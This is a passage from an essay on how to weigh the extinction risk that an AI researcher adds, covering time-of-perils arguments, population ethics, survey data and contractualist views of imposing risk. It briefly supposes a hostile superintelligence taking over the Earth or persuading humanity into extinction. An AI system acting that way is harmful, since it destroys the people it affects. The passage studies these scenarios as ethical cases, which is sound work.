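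A fall in the risk restores more of the multiplier the sooner it happens. In the next table, the risk stays at 20% for some number of centuries after this one and then falls to one in a million.

| Dangerous centuries still to come | Chance of surviving them | Future lives lost | Expected harm of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10^16 | 10 billion lives |
| 2 | 64% | 6.4 × 10^15 | 6.4 billion lives |
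| 10 | 11% | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 billion lives |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 1.8 × 10^11 | 180,000 lives |

Another thousand years at 20% would reduce the multiplier by only a factor of about nine. But after 5,000 years at that rate, the safe future would add almost nothing to the estimate.

The later risk also has to be extremely low. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to treating a risk of one in 10,000 per century as small. At that level humanity would last about a million years on average, a thousandth of the time the Earth may remain habitable. The risk has to stay low too, and nobody alive now can stop a distant generation from being careless. One century with a 10% risk would add as much danger as 100,000 centuries at one in a million.

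A gradual decline in risk can also be enough. If the risk is 10% next century and halves in each century after that, it would take about 1,700 years to reach one in a million. Humanity would still have an 81% chance of never dying out, because most of the danger would come in the first few centuries.

### Reasons to expect safety, and Thorstad's answers

Sagan thought the problem was that we lack the wisdom to match our power, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much. On unity, he points out that a country with a twentieth of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the harm from any global catastrophe, so merging all countries into one would make the stakes it faces at most twenty times larger.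 On patience, he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

The point about unity is clever, but it limits only the motive to reduce risk. Even a modest extra motive might be enough to produce a treaty that removed most of a particular danger, if that danger came from rivalry. This is a reason to hope for some reduction in risk, but the restricted estimate requires a reduction of more than 1,600-fold.

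Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument with an economic model in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research from consumption into safety. Under some conditions, a society that does this optimally reduces its risk towards zero fast enough to have a decent chance of surviving for billions of years.

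Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. First, most people who expect a catastrophe blame new technology, not consumption, and safety technology can be dangerous too. Ord, for example, opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because people would be more likely to send one towards the Earth than away from it. Second, societies may spend far less than the optimal amount on safety. Safety from extinction benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each country would prefer others to pay.

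Settling other planets could help because one disaster might not reach all of them. If ten settlements each had a separate 20% chance of destruction per century, all ten would be destroyed in the same century only about once every ten million centuries. Thorstad accepts this argument for asteroids and volcanoes, but natural dangers make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars, and people who wanted to spread a lethal disease could send it there. Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but humanity is thousands of years from building them. The earlier table shows that a 20% risk per century would be disastrous over such a long wait.

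The remaining argument, and the most relevant one for the researcher, is that aligned AI could end the danger. Very capable AI systems that did what people wanted might prevent attacks with engineered diseases, stop anyone from building hostile AI and make it possible to settle other star systems. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. This leaves a large gap, because the argument is why many people expect risk to fall.

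*Charting the precipice*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, partly fills that gap. It breaks the aligned-AI story into 18 premises and finds all of them controversial to some degree. For instance, even with aligned AI, faster progress in biology might create new weapons before anyone could defend against them. The report does not assign a probability to each premise, but it suggests that the whole story deserves a low credence, and that anyone who relied on it alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%. It also quotes a defender of the story, who puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state at over 50%.

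A long list of premises can make almost anything look unlikely. Eighteen independent premises with a 90% chance each would all be true 15% of the time, and at 75% each, 0.6% of the time. But these premises are not independent, since an AI able to prevent a pandemic could probably help with several other dangers. Rethink Priorities also includes premises that the researcher's case doesn't need. Five concern whether AI will become dangerous, and she already assumes that danger in her microdoom.

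The remaining risk also depends on how humanity avoids the AI catastrophe. If people learn to align very capable AI, they will have a powerful tool against later risks. If they survive because they never build it, or because a pause happens to hold, the same danger could return in the next century.

### What a small credence restores

Each calculation so far has used a single view of later risk. Someone who is unsure should use the expected value across views. The table below splits credence between the risk falling immediately after this century and the risk staying at 20% forever.

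| Credence in a permanent fall | Multiplier if risk falls to 0.01% | Multiplier if risk falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 |
| One in a million | 4 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^10 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 × 10^11 | 10^13 |
| 1% | 10^12 | 10^14 |
| 10% | 10^13 | 10^15 |

Someone who is 99% sure that later centuries will be as dangerous as this one can still get a multiplier of 10^14. In the last column, the safe future accounts for more than half of the total if its probability is above about four in a million.

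Averaging the risks first would hide this. With equal credence in a 20% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, the average risk is about 10%, for which the formula gives 9 × 10^10 lives. Averaging the two multipliers instead gives 5 × 10^15 lives. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises Thorstad for neglecting this kind of uncertainty and prefers Tarsney's work, which allows for a range of values for the long-run risk.

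The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the same reply with rough numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to achieve it. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which hardly matters to someone who started from a cosmic multiplier. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues more generally that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. On his view, the expected stakes can stay high even if, as Thorstad finds, the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive.

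Thorstad answered both in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025. He objects that they assign the 1% without new evidence for it. The version of the hypothesis that supports the largest multipliers combines several strong claims: that risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to put the probability of all this near 1%, or even near 10^-15. For comparison, he invents the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would give it a probability below 10^-100.

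Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to establish a particular probability. He also thought the carols were far less credible than a time of perils. That seems right, because people want to avoid dying and will keep trying to, whereas nobody is working towards compulsory carols. Ord also estimates that our ancestors faced a natural risk of roughly 0.01% a century before they had dangerous technology, so it would be hard to justify near-certainty that people will never be that safe again.

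Thorstad's objection is stronger against the most extreme version. A risk of one in a million per century is a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate for natural causes. To reach it, people would have to control every danger they create and protect themselves against most natural ones, for longer than our species has existed. A person might reasonably assign a probability of 1% or more to risk falling to 0.01% per century, and a much lower probability to it falling to one in a million. If they assign exactly 1% to the first and zero to the second, the researcher's microdoom means an expected loss of about a million future lives. That is a hundredth of what the restricted estimate implies, but still more than a hundred times the expected deaths among people alive today.

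## Deciding whether the loss of future lives is a harm

Most of the people counted in the larger multipliers will never exist if AI kills everyone. Background risk and low fertility affect how many of them there would have been, but not whether their absence is bad. If their absence isn't bad, the researcher's expected harm is 8,300 deaths, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

### Going extinct and being extinct

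In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether the state itself would be bad.

On equivalence views, the state of being extinct is not bad, and extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. The philosopher Jan Narveson held such a view and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going if people freely choose not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, a theory of which principles people could reasonably reject. Torres also holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

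On further-loss views, being extinct is bad in addition to any harm done in the process of going extinct. Proponents include Parfit, Bostrom and the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists, such as David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and the German pessimist Philipp Mainländer, think that being extinct would be better than carrying on. Almost none of them favour killing people to bring extinction about, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

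Torres applies the three positions to different ways that AI might end humanity. If a superintelligence killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, nearly everyone who holds any of the three would call it terrible. If it instead used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the last people died 120 years later, Narveson would have no complaint, Sidgwick would see a catastrophe, and Benatar would welcome it. Equivalence theorists would disagree with each other about instant, painless killing, because some agree with Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies.

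The three groups can agree that a catastrophe gets worse as more people die, but they disagree about what changes when everyone dies. On an equivalence view, extinction adds no harm beyond that done to the people who die. On a further-loss view, it adds a large further harm because future lives are lost too. On a pro-extinctionist view, it makes the outcome less bad. The larger multipliers are attempts to measure the added harm on the further-loss view.

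An equivalence theorist can still count harms besides the deaths. Torres suggests that people who knew humanity was ending might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they could not tell themselves that life would go on for others. Even if this despair were as bad for each person as dying, counting it would only double the multiplier.

### Total, critical-level and average views

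To compare theories, we can use a scale of lifetime wellbeing on which zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If humanity's future holds 10^14 lives, each at 60, then on the total view each life counts in full and the multiplier is 10^14.

On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level, and only the excess counts:

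value of the future = number of lives × (wellbeing of each − critical level)

If the level is 20, each life adds 40 points instead of 60, and the multiplier falls by a third to 6.7 × 10^13. If the level is 70, each of the same happy lives subtracts 10 points, so extinction counts as an improvement.

On the average view, what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Greaves and Ord note that this makes the continuation of humanity a matter of relative indifference, other things being equal. But continuation may still matter if future lives are better or worse on average than past ones. If the 120 billion people born so far had an average wellbeing of 50, a future averaging 60 would raise the all-time average by almost ten points, and one averaging 40 would lower it by about as much, whether that future held 10^14 lives or 10^24.

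A ten-point drop in average wellbeing is a large loss in a history of 10^14 people, because hardly anything moves an average taken over so many. Taking 60 points of wellbeing, one typical life's worth, from people who exist anyway would lower the average by 6 × 10^-13 points. Even without counting the early deaths, the researcher's microdoom lowers it by 10^-5 points in expectation, which is as bad as about 17 million such losses. A critical-level view with the level set at 50 gives the same answer.

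*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) proves a more general result of this kind. If a large enough population exists whatever we do, many theories that do not simply add up lives, including the average view, come to agree with some theory that does. So adopting the average view does not reliably avoid large stakes. The same may be true of the variable value theories described in *Population Ethics*, which approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

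### The non-identity problem

On person-affecting views, a choice is harmful only if it makes someone worse off, which causes problems even when humanity survives. Suppose a government can build a cheap dam that will burst in 300 years or an expensive one that will last. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After 300 years, almost everyone living below the cheap dam is someone who would not have been born if the government had built the expensive one. The dam bursts and kills 10,000 of these people at the age of forty, after good lives. The government's choice did not make them worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed, so on person-affecting views it did not harm them.

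The non-identity problem affects nearly every act with long-run consequences. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future would probably change which people are born, so it typically wouldn't make any future person better or worse off.

A narrow person-affecting view compares how the same individuals fare in two outcomes. It gives no reason to object to the cheap dam on behalf of the people it kills, which is hard to accept. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* rejects as implausible the strictest version, in which outcomes with different populations cannot be compared. Under that version, even the extinction of 8.3 billion people could not be compared with survival, because later generations exist only if humanity survives. A usable narrow view has to count at least the people who exist in both outcomes.

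A wide person-affecting view typically pairs each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one, and compares the pairs even when they are different individuals. The people below the cheap dam then do worse than their counterparts below the expensive one, so the cheap dam is worse. Anyone left over in the larger population has no counterpart and drops out of the comparison. (Some philosophers use "wide" for views that count being created with a good life as a benefit. On those views, the multiplier can be as large as on the total view.)

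According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Parfit concluded from the non-identity problem that the right theory "will not take a person-affecting form". But the problem doesn't settle whether to count the future lives that extinction would prevent. A wide person-affecting view can imply that building the cheap dam is wrong and still give no weight to the 10^14 people who would never exist. Its multiplier is then 8.3 billion, the same as the narrow view's.

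The wide and narrow views differ on how bad an AI takeover would be if people survived it. Suppose that 10^14 future people will live whether or not there is a takeover, but a takeover would reduce future people's wellbeing from 60 to 30 and change which people exist. On the wide view, this is as bad as losing 5 × 10^13 typical lives. On the narrow view, the effect on future people does not count as a harm.

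A better argument against both versions is that preventing a happy future seems to be a loss. If everyone alive became painlessly infertile and lived out a happy life, with machines to look after the last of them, a person-affecting view would imply that nothing had gone wrong for anyone, provided people did not mind. Many would still find it terribly sad. A defender can reply that the sadness is about unfinished work and vanished cultures, and that it is a mistake to picture the missing people as already existing and waiting to be born. This is a reasonable reply, but a defender who makes it accepts that extinction involves a loss besides the deaths.

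### The asymmetry

Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Few philosophers are equally neutral about creating someone who would live in agony. Many accept the asymmetry, the view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

Applied to the long-run future, the asymmetry has the awkward implication that extinction can be a net good. Suppose that 1% of the 10^14 future lives would be miserable, and that each miserable life is as bad as a death. Extinction then causes 8.3 billion deaths but prevents a trillion miserable lives, and the loss of the happy 99% doesn't count as a harm. The multiplier is about −10^12, so the researcher does good in expectation by raising the risk of extinction. The multiplier becomes negative once more than about one future life in 12,000 is miserable. On the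 total view, with good and bad lives given equal weight, more than half would have to be miserable.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, gives a well-known defence of the asymmetry by comparing it with promises. If I make a promise, I have a reason to keep it. I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them, but I do have a reason not to make one that I can't keep. Frick thinks that our reasons to give people wellbeing likewise depend on their existing, so we have reason to ensure that if someone exists, their life goes well. We can do this by creating a person who will be happy or by creating nobody, and we fail only by creating someone who will be miserable.

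The comparison between wellbeing and promises explains both halves of the asymmetry, but it is less clear that the two are alike. A world without promises seems to lack nothing of value, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but argue that it has problems. The forum post *Against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick makes three conceptual errors, including equivocating over what it means for a reason to concern states of affairs instead of people.

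Even if the asymmetry can be defended, the problem of the one miserable life in 12,000 remains. To solve it, happy lives must be able to offset miserable ones without anyone having a duty to create the happy ones. Pummer proposes such a view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, where the happiness in a future life can make creating that life permissible but never required. He claims that this view avoids implausible objections to having children and solves the non-identity problem.

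The idea that adding happy lives is neutral is also hard to make precise. Suppose Ann doesn't exist in one world, has a welfare level of 60 in a second, and has a level of 70 in a third. If adding her at either level leaves the world as good as before, the second and third worlds must be equally good. But she is better off in the third, and nobody is worse off. "Neutral" must therefore mean something looser than "equally good".

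On critical-range views, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a range of levels. A life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. If the range runs from 20 to 70, a life at 60 might count for anything from a gain of 40 points to a loss of 10. For 10^14 such lives, the total could be anything from a gain of 4 × 10^15 points to a loss of 10^15.

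If each of the 8.3 billion deaths counts as a loss of 30 points, the total loss is about 2.5 × 10^11, which is tiny compared with that spread. The view therefore cannot rank even the killing of everyone alive as worse than survival. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* makes the related objection that, on these views, lives with nothing good or bad in them can neutralize the goodness and badness of other lives.

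Most people don't seem to be neutral about creating happy lives. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who on the whole thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. *The Asymmetry of population ethics* (Spears, 2019) reports a survey about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought both a happy life and a miserable one would be relevant to the decision, while only 15% thought misery alone was relevant, as the asymmetry implies. The asymmetry's appeal rests heavily on an intuition that is less common than many philosophers assume, though these surveys cannot show that the asymmetry is false.

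### The repugnant conclusion

The total view also has an unwelcome implication, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with 100 points of wellbeing each have a trillion points in total, so two trillion people with 1 point each would be a better outcome.

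This matters more for the cosmic multipliers than for those confined to Earth. A future of 10^24 digital lives could be valuable through numbers alone, even if each life was drab. Someone who rejects that can still think it a great loss if 10^14 people at 60 never live.

The repugnant conclusion is surprisingly difficult to avoid because a series of apparent improvements can lead to it. One such series starts with ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding ten billion others at 1, whose lives are just worth living, looks like an improvement, since everyone who already existed is better off and the newcomers have no cause for complaint. Replacing this population with twenty billion people at 52 also looks like an improvement, since total wellbeing, average wellbeing and equality all go up. After four rounds of these two steps, there are 160 billion people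 at 10. Smaller increases at each step, repeated for more rounds, would bring the level close to zero.

Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting a step or denying that a series of improvements must end in something better. A critical-level view rejects the first step, since lives at 1 are below the critical level. But if the level is 20, adding a hundred people at 10 lowers the total by 1,000 points, while adding ten people at −50 lowers it by only 700. The view therefore implies that it would be better to create ten people in torment than a hundred people with mildly good lives. The average view has a similar problem, because adding miserable people to an even more miserable world raises the average.

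Greaves explains in *Population axiology* why these difficulties are to be expected. For several sets of plausible requirements, philosophers have proved that no theory can meet every requirement in the set, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. Gustaf Arrhenius strengthened this result in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011) by proving that the requirements still conflict when the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion is replaced with a weaker one that is harder to reject.

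The theorems rest on disputable assumptions, such as that a finite number of slight steps leads from a wonderful life to a terrible one, and they don't show which requirement is false. But they do show that one repugnant implication of the theory behind a multiplier is a poor reason to dismiss the multiplier, since every rival theory will also have an implication that somebody finds repugnant.

In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber and Venkatesh, agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the repugnant conclusion. They gave several reasons, though not every signatory accepted all of them. For example, people have a poor grasp of very large numbers and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Parfit himself came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their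 conclusions were implausible.

The statement does not endorse the total view. Several signatories, including Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, had already argued that the long-run future is enormously important, so the statement is not a neutral sample of opinion in the field. Still, their point about large numbers seems right. Nobody can picture two trillion people, so an intuition about them deserves less trust than an intuition about Ann.

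### Losses that need no unborn victims

Extinction might be bad for reasons unrelated to the happiness of people who would never exist. One is that it would leave unfinished the projects people have worked on for centuries, such as developing a complete scientific theory of the universe and building a peaceful world. The philosopher Günther Anders thought it would also make everyone who has ever lived die a second time, since nobody would be left to remember them.

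The philosopher Samuel Scheffler connects the loss to what living people care about. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so someone who values friendship, singing or jokes has a reason to regret a future without them. He also thinks that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what now gives their lives value.

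Others point to something distinctive about humanity. Ord suggests that if we are alone in the universe, extinction would remove the only beings that will ever act on what is right and wrong. Hans Jonas thought that morality has a place in the physical world because some beings are capable of responsibility, and that nobody may act in a way that destroys the possibility of such life.

None of these arguments comes with a number, but we can consider how large a number each could support. If unfinished projects make the lives of past people less valuable, the loss cannot exceed the value of the 120 billion lives so far. Losing a tenth of that value, which seems a very high estimate, would add 12 billion to the multiplier. The despondency Scheffler describes affects only people who know that the end is coming, so a sudden catastrophe might cause none of it. The regret about friendship and singing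 doesn't require anyone to know, but we can only guess at its size.

The value of having moral agents in the universe is harder to bound, because it isn't obviously worth any particular number of lives. But humanity could lose it only once, whether the future would have held 10^14 people or 10^24, so it adds a fixed amount to the estimate and isn't a reason to multiply by the number of future people. Someone who judged it as important as the lives of everyone now alive would put the researcher's expected harm at the equivalent of 16,600 deaths.

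An AI successor could also preserve part of what these arguments value. It might complete humanity's research in physics, maintain the archives, and act for moral reasons, but it would be less likely to continue human friendships and family celebrations.

### Lay judgments about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people agree with Parfit that the step from near-extinction to extinction is the greater one. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The study counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

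The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to one of four other versions. The first was about zebras. In the second, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The fourth described that future as long and better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

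| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The main British results replicated in the US sample, except that the effect of sterilisation was no longer statistically significant. Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The effect of the reminder supports this, since the reminder only mentioned what extinction rules out. The utopian version is harder to interpret because participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and they may have been reacting partly to that.

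A person can also answer "uniquely bad" while accepting a multiplier much smaller than 10^14. If badness rises in proportion to deaths, the first difference is 80% of the population, and the second is 20% plus whatever else extinction takes away. The second is greater if that extra loss is worth more than 60% of the population, or about five billion lives. So even the majority in the utopian version needed to accept only a multiplier above about 13 billion.

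Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, did not repeat the comparison of catastrophes, but they did ask whether extinction within a century would be bad. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two US surveys and one Chinese survey thought it would be, and most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. In an earlier US sample from Schubert and colleagues, 78% thought extinction would be bad. Among the reasons that US participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two concern losses beyond the deaths themselves, but neither is simply about the absence of happy lives.

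Participants nevertheless ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues also gave some people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions, and told them to apply it, but this did not change how highly they prioritised preventing extinction. They may not think the stakes are astronomical, or they may not set priorities by multiplying probabilities by stakes. In either case, public opinion offers little support for using the largest multipliers or for counting only the deaths.

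### The multiplier on each view

The table uses the same imagined future in every row, with 10^14 lives at 60 if humanity survives, except that 1% of those lives are miserable in the asymmetry row. The unit is one typical life, and the death of a person now alive counts as one.

| View | Stakes multiplier | Expected effect of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10^14 | 100 million lives lost |
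| Critical level of 20 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 67 million lives lost |
| Average view, past average of 50 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 17 million lives lost |
| Critical range of 20 to 70 | None | No verdict |
| Narrow person-affecting view | 8.3 × 10^9 | 8,300 deaths |
| Wide person-affecting view | 8.3 × 10^9 | 8,300 deaths |
| Asymmetry, with no offsetting | −10^12 | About a million miserable lives prevented, net of deaths |

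An equivalence theorist who counts only deaths would use the same figure as someone with a person-affecting view. Someone who also counts unfinished projects or humanity's distinctive value would add a fixed amount of their own choosing to that figure.

The estimates in the person-affecting rows could be far too low if people alive now might live for an extremely long time. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below about 1%, and he imagined lives of perhaps billions of subjective years. A 1% chance of living a billion years gives each person ten million expected years, or 8.3 × 10^16 life-years for everyone alive. That is about eleven times the total in 10^14 lives of 75 years. A person-affecting view can therefore produce a larger multiplier than the total view does for future generations on Earth, if the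 millionth year of a life is worth as much as the first.

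## Deciding what a contributor answers for

Someone who has settled how bad extinction would be still has to decide how much of that badness the researcher is responsible for. An expected-harm estimate could help with four different questions: whether she should do the work, whether she can justify the risk to the people exposed to it, how much blame she deserves, and what compensation she owes.

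These questions often have different answers. A drunk driver who gets home safely deserves blame but owes nobody compensation. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van may have to pay a great deal, although he did nothing wrong. A factory owner might pay fairly for every injury and still be unable to justify the danger to a neighbour who never agreed to it. So the multiplier that suits one use may be wrong for another.

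### Choosing what to do

The case for the larger multipliers is strongest here. If the researcher thinks losing future lives would be a real loss, she has no good reason to ignore it when deciding whether to take the job. But many people deny that we must always do what has the best results, so a large loss does not by itself show that she ought to refuse.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* tries to close this gap with a "stakes-sensitivity argument", which has two premises:

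1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, a person ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all these conditions.

A side-constraint is a rule against some kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. A personal prerogative is a permission to put one's own life and projects ahead of the general good. If both premises are true, people facing these decisions ought to choose something close to the best option, and Greaves and MacAskill think that choice will also be close to the best for the far future.

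The first premise conflicts only with extreme positions, such as Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. It is compatible with the views that torture might be wrong however much good it did, and that parents may always save their own child. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that war can override permissions people normally have, such as living with their families and avoiding serious danger. Some philosophers deny that outcomes can be good or bad overall, so they cannot accept the premise as it stands. But they still have to explain why minor rules may be broken when a huge amount is at stake, and their explanation may well lead to the same conclusions.

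Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of decision. Greaves and MacAskill were thinking of people deciding how to spend money or which career to follow. A donor who moves her donations from malaria nets to pandemic prevention breaks no moral rule and gives up little. How much of her income she must give away is less clear. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, but doubt that most people in rich countries are anywhere near it.

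They made this argument about how to do good, whereas the researcher is adding to a danger. This difference strengthens the argument when the question is whether she should stop, because a constraint against endangering people gives her another reason to stop. Her main sacrifice would be a change of job.

The argument is much weaker as a justification for imposing risk. Suppose her work adds one microdoom now but removes two from a danger two centuries away. With a multiplier of 10^14, she saves a net hundred million lives in expectation. She also causes 8,300 expected deaths among people alive now, who gain nothing because they will die before the later danger arrives. If exposing them to that risk violates a serious side-constraint, the first premise does not apply.

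Opponents of killing can disagree about this case. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* describes a view on which killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible, because the benefit is far larger than the harm. The ratio here is about 12,000 to one, which falls between those two. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would justify atrocities, partly because there is almost always another way to do about as much long-term good. That reply is sensible here too, so the researcher should first look for a way to reduce the later danger without endangering anybody now.

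When the estimate is used to guide choices, it also treats causing a risk and failing to remove one as equally bad. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. At that rate, $100 million removes a microdoom, so a billionaire who spends that much on a yacht forgoes as much expected value as the researcher destroys. This comparison is useful to a billionaire deciding what to do with the money, but it poorly describes what the two have done to other people, since only the researcher has put anyone in danger.

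### Justifying the risk to those exposed

Contractualists ask whether someone could justify an act to each person it affects. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, not because it would lower total happiness.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. A contractualist counts only the last two, which are harms to existing people. The multiplier is then 8.3 billion deaths, plus some amount for the distress of people who know extinction is coming.

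A possible person born in the year 3000 causes trouble for this theory because they will never exist to object if the researcher's work leads to extinction, and will have lost nothing if it doesn't. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge what Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about merely possible people. Someone alive in 3000 might resent learning that the researcher had gambled with their existence, but the gamble would have turned out well for them, so their complaint seems a weak basis for a multiplier of 10^14.

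Extinction without deaths is harder for a contractualist to condemn. If somebody secretly made everyone infertile with a painless chemical, those who wanted children would have a strong complaint. But if everyone had already decided not to have children, the poisoner would have taken away an option that nobody wanted. According to Torres, Finneron-Burns accepts that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time. A contractualist can still object that the sterilisation was involuntary, but that objection makes the act sound like a serious breach of medical ethics, and many people would think it was much worse.

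This is a good reason to doubt that contractualism covers the whole of morality. It matters less in the researcher's case, because their microdoom is a risk of killing people who want to live.

Contractualists can still count future people who will exist anyway. Curran assumes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that they have the same sort of complaints about their wellbeing as people alive today. If the researcher's work made it more likely that AI systems would mistreat a surviving humanity for centuries, the victims could object (leaving aside that her work might also change who is born). The larger multipliers fail on this view because they count people whose lives extinction would prevent, not because those people are far in the future.

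A person with 40 years left loses about 21 minutes of expected life from a one-in-a-million risk of immediate death. A child with 70 years left loses 37 minutes, and someone with one year left loses 32 seconds. The researcher would have to offer each of them something that makes up for this loss. If her work also brings better medicine closer, she might be able to tell each of them that they gain more than they lose.

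A contributor who defends the risk as being in people's interests would have to be able to say so to each of them. An average gain, like the one in Bostrom's longevity calculation, could consist of large gains for people who are old or ill and a loss for healthy children, who could have waited for a safer version of the technology. Häggström's demand for majority consent goes further, because it would let people turn down a risk even if accepting it were in their interests.

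### Whether many small risks add up

A loss of twenty-one minutes gives each person only a small complaint. Across 8.3 billion people, the loss totals 332,000 life-years, but many contractualists refuse to add complaints together in this way.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates their reasons with a driverless train that is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but doing so will make all the passengers very late. However many passengers there are, it seems wrong to let the man die to save them time. On a fully aggregative view, a large enough number of delays would outweigh his death. A non-aggregative view compares the man's complaint with each passenger's separately, so saving him always takes priority. On a partially aggregative view, smaller complaints can add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the largest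 one. Ten people facing paralysis might outweigh one person facing death, but no number of late passengers could.

Curran then applies this to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But it raises each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment makes each patient almost certain to survive. Someone who refuses to add up the citizens' complaints will therefore pay for the treatment.

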